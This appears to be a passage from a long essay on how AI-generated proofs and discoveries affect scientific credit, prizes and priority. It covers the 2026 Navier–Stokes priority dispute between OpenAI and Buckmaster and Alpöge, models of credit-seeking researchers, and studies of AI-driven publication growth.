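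On the other side, the institute offered the money for "a complete mathematical solution", which Alpöge and Claude have produced. Adding a condition afterwards looks unfair. A correct proof is also useful before anyone understands it. Many papers prove results by assuming the hypothesis is true, and those results now hold without that assumption. Mathematicians also sometimes accept a result without fully understanding its proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases, and mathematicians came to accept the theorem without working through all the cases by hand.

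It also matters whose understanding the institute means. If the winner has to understand the proof, the prize tests personal achievement, and Alpöge could meet the requirement by learning the parts he doesn't know. If other mathematicians have to understand it, his prize depends on their work. No clause provides money for those people, since clause 8b covers only earlier work. The same thing happened with the Poincaré conjecture. Several teams spent years writing out the details of Perelman's argument, but the institute offered the prize to Perelman alone.

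An understandable proof could also come from somebody else. Mowshowitz mentions the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo, who has a 940-page manuscript on a different approach but says it is far from ready. Clay's rules don't guarantee the prize to the first solution. If a later proof were much easier to follow, the institute could in principle consider both, and a strict requirement that the proof be understood might favour the later one.

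The fairest reading of "required" is probably that it limits when the institute pays, not whom it pays. A proof must be examined for at least two years anyway, and mathematicians will have learned a good deal about this one by then. Refusing Alpöge the prize because other people, or a later version of Claude, supplied an explanation would be much harder to justify under the present rules.

### Prizes for people

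The Nobel committees have already rewarded researchers for building AI. In 2024 the physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for early work on neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. Half of that year's chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins using software his group had developed.

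By the time of the award, AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins. The chemistry committee was honouring the method, so it did not have to decide who discovered each shape. Hassabis and Jumper had also chosen the problem and led the work on a system to solve it. Anthropic's engineers did not build Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the AlphaFold prize only weakly supports their claim to credit for that proof. It does not directly support Alpöge's claim, because he is being considered for what he did with a model.

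No more than three people can share a Nobel Prize in the sciences. The main AlphaFold paper had 34 authors, so most of them could not have received a share even if the committee had thought their work equally good. If an AI agent discovered a drug, a committee might have to choose between the chemist who set the goal, the team that ran the clinical trials and the hundreds of people who built the model. Large physics experiments have had this problem for decades, but AI adds another group of people with a plausible claim.

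The Breakthrough Prizes, worth $3 million each, treat shared work differently in mathematics and physics. For mathematics, the Breakthrough Prize's *Rules* recognise "a single person's contribution", and the committee may split the prize only in exceptional circumstances. For physics, the *Rules* let any number of people share the prize, and in 2025 more than 13,000 researchers at CERN did. Neither set of rules mentions AI. The physics rules could easily cover a user and a whole team of developers. The mathematics committee would have to work out how much of a proof was one person's contribution, with little evidence except that person's account and the logs.

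The Fields Medal, which the International Mathematical Union awards every four years to mathematicians under forty, raises a further difficulty because it recognises both existing work and "the promise of future achievement", according to Plus Maths' *The Fields Medals 2026* (2026). If a model supplied the main idea of a proof, the theorem is better evidence of what the model will do next than of what the person will. A committee could still find promise in the person's judgement about which problem to choose and which approaches to pursue, and Alpöge's account suggests that he had plenty of such judgement. But a list of theorems would no longer be enough, so the committee would need to see how the work was done.

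## Who was first when labs, models and users work on the same problem?

The origins of a result are hardest to trace when several groups reach it at nearly the same time, as happened in September 2026 with the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The public dates make it fairly clear who announced what first, but not whether OpenAI's proof drew on the unpublished work of two mathematicians who had been using OpenAI's software. OpenAI holds most of the records that could show whether it did.

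### The earlier programme

The Clay Mathematics Institute's problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Solving any one of the problem's four official versions is enough. Versions A and B require a proof that no blowup happens without an outside force. Versions C and D require an example of a breakdown, and the solver may add an outside force as long as it is smooth. Researchers often work in parallel on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid.

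Most of the field came to rely on computer simulations of possible blowups, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Luis Martínez-Zoroa used a different method in his 2021 dissertation and developed it with his adviser in Madrid, Diego Córdoba. They start with a smooth flow and add a small ripple at a much finer scale, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (2026). The existing flow amplifies the ripple until it dominates, and then they add an even finer one. Each ripple needs a small push from outside. By 2023 the pair had used this method to produce a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but the pushes added up to a rough force, which the Clay problem doesn't allow.

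### From the August proof to the September releases

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge set out to make the force smooth. Buckmaster says the collaboration was personal and that neither his university nor Alpöge's employer, Anthropic, was officially involved. They used several AI models, including Claude, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

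The August and September dates below come from Buckmaster's account and from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The November date comes from Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge get a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
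| 22 August | Lean confirms the proof, and they begin turning a nearly unreadable AI-written text into a paper |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems have fallen, and sets agents to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster, who has also heard a rumour, writes to a mathematician at OpenAI |
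| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first of them started |
| 6 September | Lean confirms OpenAI's proof, and OpenAI staff speak to Buckmaster |
| 7 September | Just before midnight, Buckmaster and Alpöge release three results, including the Euler one |
| 8 September | About twelve hours later, OpenAI releases its Navier–Stokes proof |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster release a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force |

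OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, along with some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and found a blowup with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, showed them the Euler proof, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents. At a news conference, OpenAI said a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*.

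The rumour was wrong, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a related problem, not a Millennium problem. It also made them publish early, when they had wanted several more weeks to rewrite the proofs. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

### The charge and the reply

Buckmaster became suspicious when OpenAI told him its proof used an outside force. He knew of almost nobody else trying that approach, and he doubted that a model would find it within days from the problem statement alone. He says he asked twice whether the model had trained on his Codex sessions and got no answer the second time. He has also said that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and isn't accusing anyone.

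OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. Two groups that read the same papers may well choose the same approach, so the shared approach is weak evidence of a leak. Versions C and D mention the force explicitly, and OpenAI says it assigned agents to both. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also published their method, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

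OpenAI's best-known counterargument, that the proofs differ significantly, isn't strong either, because a hint about which route works would be valuable even if every later step were different. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Euler proof used quite different means from the pair's, while its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method.

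The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI offered. OpenAI says it believed that the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, and that it proposed a joint announcement recognising their priority. Buckmaster says OpenAI made two proposals in the calls on 6 September. In one, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write up OpenAI's result, crediting the model. He says that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Buckmaster also says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

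TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denies trying to take credit from Alpöge. Bubeck says that when he remarked that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, he was talking about a rewrite of OpenAI's own proof, which he thought a rival's employee should not author. He also says that the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, and that he therefore could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. He apologised for the comment about Buckmaster's career, calling it an extremely poor choice of words. No independent party has checked either account of the calls.

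OpenAI had little to lose by giving away academic credit. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck promised the pair all the accolades, and OpenAI said it would not claim the million dollars. It wanted to show what its new model could do, and it would have achieved that whoever's name was on the paper. If Buckmaster had accepted, he would have been taking credit for a proof he had never seen. Writing up somebody else's finished argument would also not meet the usual conditions for authorship.

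### Who was first to what

On the dates alone, there is little to argue about:

| Blowup result | First to announce it |
|---|---|
| Euler, rough outside force | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, by 2023 |
| Euler, smooth outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 7 September 2026 |
| Euler, no outside force | OpenAI, 8 September 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes, smooth outside force | OpenAI, 8 September 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes, no outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November 2026 |

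OpenAI accepts the second row. The last row is the strongest Navier–Stokes result in the table. A force of zero counts as smooth, so a blowup without any force also answers version C. OpenAI still has priority for the version it solved first.

In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu also published a proof for the Euler equations without a force. OpenAI had already reported such a result, but this proof is in a paper that people can read. Tao ranked the month's results by how well mathematicians had digested them and put this one first. The new Navier–Stokes paper still needed a proper write-up. It builds an approximate solution numerically, then proves that an exact one lies nearby, which was one of the approaches experts had expected to work. Both proofs have Lean versions, and both relied heavily on AI.

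Judging credit by dates alone undervalues the people who made the later results possible. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Clay problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the proof a milestone but said that its strategy was closely related to one from Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites. Clay can recognise such earlier insights when it awards a prize, but most of this credit will have to come from other mathematicians. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta that it would have been nice to finish the work themselves but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

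### Could the drafts have reached OpenAI's model?

If a company trains its model on users' conversations, the model may learn something from one user's draft and later produce a similar idea in answer to someone else's question, even if no employee has read the draft. OpenAI said in its announcement that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, but could not rule this out.

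Removing names protects privacy much better than it protects priority. An idea for a proof works just as well without its author's name attached.

The next day OpenAI went further, telling the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Those two months include the August breakthrough, so the statement, if true, rules out the most damaging possibility. But it covers only Buckmaster's use of Codex during that period. The earlier admission referred to both men and to all of OpenAI's products, so the two statements don't contradict each other, and the later one doesn't address Alpöge's prompts or older drafts.

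Whether OpenAI can train on a user's chats depends partly on the type of account. OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, and people with personal accounts can opt out, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Live Science could not establish which type Buckmaster had. Opting out late may not help much, because it does not remove earlier chats that were eligible for use, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026). That article is about contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations, and it does not connect them to Navier–Stokes.

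Other mathematicians have had the same worry. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, relays a report that Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun believe their ChatGPT discussions of a conjecture about infinite groups contributed to a proof that OpenAI announced in August. The account is second-hand and describes only a suspicion, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI's model used their ideas.

Such suspicions are hard to test. Suppose Ines describes her half-finished strategy to a chatbot in March, and in May the chatbot's maker announces a proof of her conjecture along the same lines. The company may have trained the model on her chat. An employee may have read it, or a colleague may have mentioned her idea at a conference. The model may also have found the strategy without her, perhaps in the papers that inspired her. The published proof could look the same in every case. After months on the problem, Ines will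 also tend to see her own ideas in any solution.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic has faced a similar complaint in biology. In September 2026 it said about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported the complaint in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026).

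Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, according to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

If Anthropic is right about its data, coincidence is quite plausible. Two teams searching the same DNA sequences for relatives of CRISPR could easily notice the same gene cluster. Mestre's explanation doesn't require a data leak either. A biologist at the company who already knew which enzyme families looked promising could have pointed the agents at them. The agents' instructions would show whether anyone did.

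Priority is also less clear here than in mathematics. A proof is finished when it is correct, but as of early October nobody knew what the enzyme system does. The Copenhagen team, Anthropic or a third group could still earn most of the credit by finding out.

### Two proofs on the same day

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Scott Aaronson described the releases that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas look almost alike, but the determinant is fairly quick to compute, while the new result shows that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent efficiently for large tables. The computer scientist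 Lance Fortnow called it the most important complexity result of the year "for now" in his November post *VP ≠ VNP*.

Anthropic was first by the usual rule. But the order of release is weak evidence of who found a proof first, because either company could have had one and waited to release it. It also can't show whether the two efforts were independent.

A short gap between two proofs of the same result used to be good evidence of independence, because nobody could read a rival's announcement and write a long proof the same day. It is still some evidence. OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours for Navier–Stokes and another 17 for the Lean version, so a lab that releases a full proof on the same day as its rival probably began before the announcement, though it could have begun after hearing a rumour. A gap of a week would no longer show that the lab had started on its own, because agents that fast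 could produce the proof in that time.

### Results that were already in print

Sometimes the first person to solve a problem published the solution decades ago. Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists which are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, because "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Weil deleted the post.

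A model that quickly finds a lost proof saves mathematicians a lot of time, but the credit for the theorem belongs to whoever proved it. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to have stayed open, according to Scientific American. He had seen such problems before, and enough searching on Google had eventually turned up a solution.

The mistake was easy to correct because GPT-5 pointed to the papers. It would have been harder to correct if the model had reproduced a forgotten proof from its training data without a citation. Lean would have accepted the proof, and the model's users might honestly have thought it was new. The same could happen with an unpublished draft, but then nobody could find the original by searching the literature.

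### What a rumour is worth

Knowing that a problem can be solved has always helped rivals, as Bell Laboratories realised when it kept the transistor secret, but labs can now act on that knowledge faster. Suppose a run costs $15 million and the lab thinks a famous proof would be worth $100 million in publicity and sales. The run is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 15%. A lab that puts the chance at 5% won't try it, but a rumour that somebody else's AI has solved the problem might raise the estimate to 30%.

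A rumour can prompt an attempt even if it reveals no method or turns out to be false. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made the attempt because it had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem and was curious whether its own could. OpenAI says the jump in its new model's abilities was another reason, so it might have tried soon anyway. Still, Live Science quotes Tao warning that a mere rumour can now set off an AI effort large enough to solve a problem before the original researchers have time to develop their project.

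Few others could have responded in the same way. Even a university mathematician with $15 million to spend could not have repeated the run in September, because OpenAI wasn't selling access to the model. The European Mathematical Society called this a major problem for open science and equal opportunity. OpenAI's advantage has grown since then. On 6 October it released 712 mathematics papers. Fortnow's post about them, *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), describes the model behind them as still unreleased. Alpöge had a similar advantage because he used an internal Anthropic model for the Riemann proof.

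### What the records can prove

Researchers have several ways to document a discovery, and each answers a different question.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Dated preprint | The authors had this argument by that date | When they found it, or where the ideas came from |
| Public Lean file | A correct proof of the stated theorem existed by that date | Who or what devised the proof |
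| Published hash of a private file | Somebody had that exact file by that date | Whether the file is correct, until its owner reveals it |
| Prompt and agent logs | What people asked for, and where an idea first appeared in the run | What the model had already learned in training |
| Training-data records | Whether a user's drafts were in the data | Whether the drafts made any difference |

Lean files have become a way to claim a theorem before explaining it, as Fortnow observed in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Buckmaster and Alpöge held back a fourth result because Lean had not finished checking it. A Lean file on the author's computer is weak evidence of its date, because the author can change the computer's clock. A public website's record or a witness is better evidence. Tao (2026) described Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler result on the social network Mastodon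 at 12:27 a.m. New York time on 8 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement.

Hashes let researchers prove they had an idea by a certain date without revealing it. They publish a short number computed from a file and release the file later, when anyone can check that the two match. Galileo did much the same in 1610, when he sent other astronomers scrambled sentences about what he had seen through his telescope. A hash published on 22 August would have proved that Buckmaster and Alpöge had their Euler proof by then, which OpenAI concedes anyway. It would not have shown whether OpenAI's agents got help from the proof.

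Answering that question requires OpenAI's own records. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, which could reveal whether anyone typed in a hint. The agents' messages to one another, 2.7 million for Navier–Stokes alone, could reveal when they first tried an outside force and which paper they had been reading. Ruling out an influence through training would require searching the training data for the drafts. Finding nothing would be strong evidence for OpenAI, provided the search was independent and also covered summaries or rewritten versions of the chats.

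If the search did find the drafts, an investigator could give the same problem to a version of the model that had never trained on them. If that version succeeded, it would show that the model could have solved the problem without the drafts. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model may fail at a problem it has solved before. Each attempt might cost millions of dollars, so this is realistic only for the most important disputes.

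### Norms for sharing and release

Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation into how OpenAI's work began. On 11 September, twenty-five Fields medallists, including Tao, published a declaration. According to Torres, it says that rushed announcements raise "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces the declaration.

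Joint release is the easiest norm to adopt, and OpenAI proposed a form of it. It works best when both sides have a result and neither depends on the other's goodwill. Buckmaster had to respond within days to a company that had finished its proof and could publish at any time. An agreement would be fairer if both sides made it before knowing who would finish first.

An embargo would give the original researchers more time. OpenAI's proposal to post one day after the pair was in effect a very short embargo. A lab that starts work on a problem after hearing of somebody else's progress could instead agree to wait a few months before announcing its result. The lab would then run the risk that a third company might publish in the meantime. Researchers could also abuse the embargo by claiming to be close to a solution when they weren't, so they would probably have to deposit a dated draft with a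 neutral party first.

Data guarantees deal with leaks more directly. Under enterprise terms, companies already promise not to train on a customer's work by default, and labs could extend this promise to every researcher who asks. But customers can't easily check that the promise is kept, and a mathematician whose data is fully protected could still be beaten to a result because a colleague mentioned the project to someone.

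A Caltech mathematics competition planned for the end of October, with Anthropic and OpenAI among its sponsors, required teams to publish their entire process, including failed attempts. If a lab did the same for a disputed proof, outsiders would have most of what they need to judge it. But the lab would also show its rivals how its agents work, which is probably why it would be reluctant to publish the full record.

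## What do the changed rewards lead researchers to do?

Mathematicians who fear that an AI lab will beat them to a result have a reason to publish quickly and say little about unfinished work. AI also makes papers much faster to produce, so in theory researchers who want credit should publish more papers and check each one less. The number of papers has risen, most of all in mathematics in 2026, but the studies that measured the rise did not measure how carefully authors checked their work.

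### Choosing a project for the credit

Philosophers of science have built models in which researchers do whatever will bring them the most credit. Real researchers have other motives too, but the models show which way the rewards push them. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a group of chemists who all want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or guess at its structure and build models of it. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. If each chemist picks the method more likely to work, they all use X-rays, and they will never find the structure if only guesswork can reveal it.

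Chemists who want a prize behave differently. Kitcher assumed that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win, so each chemist's chance falls as more people use the same method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are eighty chemists, that X-rays have a 50% chance of working and guesswork 30%, and that only one of the methods can work. With fifty chemists on X-rays and thirty on guesswork, each has a 1% chance of the prize, and nobody gains by switching. The group's chance of finding the structure is then close to 80%, provided thirty people are enough to test guesswork properly. If all eighty used X-rays, it would be 50%.

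Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used a similar idea to explain why the first finder gets nearly all the credit. The rule steers researchers towards different projects, and Strevens argued that it does so especially well when a second success adds little to the first. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence assumes findings are reliable, while the rule discourages the repeat studies that would show whether they are.

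Ambition can also keep researchers on the same method. If a method is useless until a dozen people work on it, one chemist who tries it alone will probably get nowhere, so everyone stays with the popular method. Kitcher noted that a laboratory director could avoid this by moving a whole team at once. AI agents might help in the same way, since one researcher could direct enough of them to give an unpopular method a fair try. But AI helps with some problems more than others. Researchers who want credit will probably move towards the problems it makes easier, and the others may get even less attention.

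### The reward for skipping checks

Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, modelled how sure a scientist should be before publishing. Greater certainty takes more time, and the last few percentage points take the most. Peer review catches only some errors, and a wrong paper that gets through may still earn some credit because people often go on citing refuted work. That credit is more than the paper is worth to science, and the paper may do harm. The scientist therefore earns credit fastest by publishing with less certainty than would be best for science.

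Some invented values can illustrate Heesen's general argument. Let *p* be the probability that a result will hold up, and suppose, as in Heesen's own illustration, that the number of papers a scientist finishes per year is proportional to 1 − *p*². Suppose also that journals accept every correct paper and half of the wrong ones, and that a published paper earns 1 unit of credit if correct and 0.4 if wrong. Credit per year is then proportional to (*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*))(1 − *p*²), which is highest when *p* is 0.5. If each published error instead does 0.4 units of harm to science, the value to science is proportional to (*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*))(1 − *p*²), which is highest when *p* is about 0.64. An ambitious scientist would therefore publish when 50% sure, although science would benefit most if they waited until they were about 64% sure. Even a selfless scientist would not wait for certainty, because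 they would never finish a paper.

If reviewers caught every error, the two levels would be the same. Heesen also points out that rushing could spread without anyone planning it, because people who rush earn more credit and are more likely to stay in science. Heesen concedes that other motives could offset the incentive to rush, but thinks they would cancel it exactly only by coincidence.

In this model, one thing that limits rushing is that a paper takes time to write however little the author checks it. AI removes much of that time. The numbers in this table are invented too:

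| | Weeks to produce a paper | Weeks to check it | Checked papers in 30 weeks | Unchecked papers in 30 weeks | Effect of skipping the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Output × 1.5 |
| With AI | 1 | 5 | 5 | 30 | Output × 6 |

Checking takes as long as it always did, but it now makes up five-sixths of the work instead of a third. Before AI, researchers who skipped it gained credit faster only if an unchecked paper earned more than two-thirds as much credit as a checked one. With AI, that threshold falls to one-sixth. Checking also becomes riskier for anyone racing to publish, since a rival with the same AI could write five papers while a careful author checks one.

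The example's most important omission is the damage to an author's reputation from being caught. Suppose colleagues expose one unchecked paper in ten as wrong. Before AI, checking was worthwhile if each exposure lost the author more than about three papers' worth of credit, but with AI the loss has to be more than about eight papers' worth.

Other omissions make the incentive look stronger than it probably is. Journals may reject more of the unchecked papers, and websites may limit how many an author can post. If everyone publishes thirty papers, each one will impress colleagues less. Many researchers check their work because they want it to be right. AI can also speed up checking. If the check took one week instead of five, skipping it would only double output. Mathematicians who can verify a proof in Lean may be close to checking that quickly, but biologists who have to repeat an experiment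 are not.

### Do researchers who use AI publish more?

One widely reported study, posted by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in November 2024, shows why numbers in this area need care. According to The Decoder, it claimed that teams using an AI tool at a US company with over a thousand researchers produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovations. After an internal review, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper acknowledged in a footnote, had raised concerns with the university. They made their doubts public because the paper was influencing discussions of AI and science even though no journal had published it.

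In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.1 million publicly available papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, on the biology site bioRxiv and on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. They searched the abstracts for word patterns typical of language models and treated authors as AI users from their first matching abstract. Compared with similar authors who had no match, these authors' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The increase was as high as 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom had probably spent a lot of time writing in a second language.

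*Scientific production in the era of large language models* dates AI use in a way that makes the increase in output look larger than it was, according to Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet's (2026) *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*. It dates an author's AI use from their first paper that matches a sign of AI use, so the month before is always a month without a match. Authors are most likely to have such a month when they post few papers, which makes their later output look high by comparison. In a simple version of Renault and colleagues' model, if a fifth of papers matched purely by chance, output would seem to rise by 25% even if nothing had changed. When they repeated the analysis on real papers but treated the words "data", "paper" or "find" as the sign of AI use, they found about the same rise as in their reconstruction of the original analysis.

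Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the bias is real but disputed that it explains the whole increase. They identified AI users from papers posted in 2023, then compared the same people's output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, while the same comparison for years before ChatGPT showed no rise. Another test, which included future AI users in the comparison group, found a rise of about 7%, which they consider a lower bound.

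The original figure of 36% for arXiv is therefore probably too high. The smaller figures don't prove that AI caused the rise either, since researchers who were about to have a productive year may also have been more eager to try AI. These figures also reflect the use of models from before mid-2024, which mostly helped with writing.

### The surge of 2026

Contaldi (2026) counted papers and their authors instead of trying to detect AI text. Outside computer science, arXiv submissions grew by about 8% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, so chatbots had no visible effect. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions were 17% above that trend. The change came soon after companies released models that could work on their own for long periods. Mathematics submissions grew most, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026.

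In under four hours, an AI agent gathered the data for Contaldi's own paper, analysed it and wrote a complete draft, interacting with Contaldi about sixty times. Contaldi thinks the same analysis would ordinarily have taken at least a working week. The four hours don't include Contaldi's later review.

Much of the growth in mathematics papers may come from causes that also affect other fields. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) found 33.5% more mathematics papers in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, but only an 11.9% excess after allowing for growth in other fields. This adjustment is a sensible way to remove general causes, such as more people starting to use arXiv, but it also removes part of AI's effect if AI increased output in those other fields.

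About two-thirds of the increase between the two Septembers came from more distinct authors posting, rather than from each author posting more papers that month. Contaldi concludes that a few prolific people are not the main cause. But this doesn't show that most of the additional authors are newcomers, because many mathematicians post only a few papers a year. If they all doubled their output, nearly twice as many names would appear in any given month, and most would still appear only once. *The Generative AI Gold Rush* followed individual authors over time and found more people posting repeatedly, as well as more papers from people who had previously posted little.

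More researchers are also publishing alone. The table shows how the number of papers changed between January–September 2025 and the same months of 2026, leaving out papers also listed under computer science.

| Field | Papers with one author | Papers with several authors |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +70% | +33% |
| Condensed matter physics | +71% | +13% |
| Quantitative biology | +44% | −9% |
| Experimental particle physics | +28% | +6% |

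Contaldi included experimental particle physics as a comparison because its papers report measurements that large collaborations make and an AI agent can't. The number of single-author papers rose there too, but after a fall in 2025, and over two years it grew more slowly than the number of other papers in the field. In quantitative biology, researchers published more papers alone even though the field's total output fell.

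These counts don't show which papers used AI or whether they are any good. The timing fits AI agents well, and so does the pattern across fields, with the largest increases where a person can do all the work at a desk. But the one available survey found that mathematicians had adopted a popular coding agent less than researchers in other fields had. Contaldi's explanation is that a field's increase depends on how well AI does its main task, and that the new models prove theorems well.

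### What polished writing still shows

When AI can do the writing, readers learn less about a paper from how well it reads. Kusumegi and colleagues scored abstracts for complexity, using sentence length and syllables per word, and then checked which papers had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

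Publication within eighteen months is a rough measure of quality, and other differences between the papers could explain part of the result. Still, the reversal is what one would expect if fluent writing no longer takes effort and knowledge of the subject. Kusumegi and colleagues predict that busy reviewers will rely more on an author's reputation and university, though they did not measure whether this is happening. Such a shift would hurt some of the researchers AI has helped with their English.

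### Which problems do researchers choose?

The largest study of research topics mostly concerns older kinds of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, the 0.75% that used AI methods such as neural networks. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations.

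Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how widely samples of papers were spread. The AI papers were 4.63% less spread out. Papers that built on the same AI work also cited one another 22% less often than papers that built on the same non-AI work, so more researchers may have been doing similar things without noticing. Data availability best explained this concentration, while a topic's earlier impact and funding made almost no difference.

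We would expect this narrowing from Kitcher's model, because credit-seeking researchers move to where their chances are good, and older AI methods need a lot of data to work. The narrowing is small, though, and Hao and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. Their results for recent language models are preliminary.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors cited more books, slightly newer work and less famous papers after they began using language models. This looks like the opposite of the earlier finding, but both can be true, because someone can read more widely while working on the same popular problem as everyone else.

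Mathematics offers better evidence on how people use the new models. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) used a language model to read all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 and record what their authors disclosed about AI. The share reporting a substantive use, such as help with a proof, rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. Between March and July, monthly submissions rose by about 1,200, and the number reporting a substantive use rose by about 400. Some of those 400 would probably have appeared without AI, but other authors surely used it and didn't say so. Growing willingness to disclose could also explain part of the increase in reported use.

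AI use varied widely between fields. Authors reported substantive AI use in 13% of papers in metric geometry and 12% in combinatorics, but in only about 2% in numerical analysis and partial differential equations. Jin and colleagues can't tell whether mathematicians are moving to fields where AI already works or just using it more in those fields. The fields with the most disclosed AI use are not always those that grew the most. Differential geometry nearly tripled between the two Septembers Contaldi compared, yet only 4% of its papers in Jin and colleagues' sample reported substantive AI use.

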